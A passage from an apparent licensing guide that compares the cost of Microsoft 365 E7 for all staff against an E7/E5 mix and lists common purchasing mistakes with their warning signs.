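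A large discount can also justify buying E7 for everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, E7 for 300 and E5 for the rest costs $71,700 a month at list price. E7 for everyone costs the same at about 28% off. If all 1,000 need Agent 365, the mixture costs $82,200, and a 17% discount on E7 is enough to match it. These comparisons hold only if Microsoft offers no discount on the mixture and the E7 discount lasts for the whole term.

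### Common mistakes and how to notice them

Buyers can easily make the mistake of choosing E7 for a feature that Microsoft has announced but not finished. Office Watch counted 215 new features at the Ignite conference in November and found that only 76 were generally available, most of them for Azure. Autopilot and Code were not among the 76.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Buying for unfinished features | The main reason for the purchase is still in preview or in the Frontier program |
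| Comparing only first-year prices | The cost comparison has no column for the final year or the next renewal |
| Treating a step-up as paperwork | An executive has agreed before IT has produced any usage figures |
| Licensing too many people | After three months, many licence holders have not opened Copilot in the past month |
| Paying twice for the same function | The old VPN or security supplier is still sending invoices after the planned end date |
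| Leaving out usage charges | The budget has a line for seats but none for credits |
| Buying too few Agent 365 licences | The admin center shows far more users of premium agents than licences |
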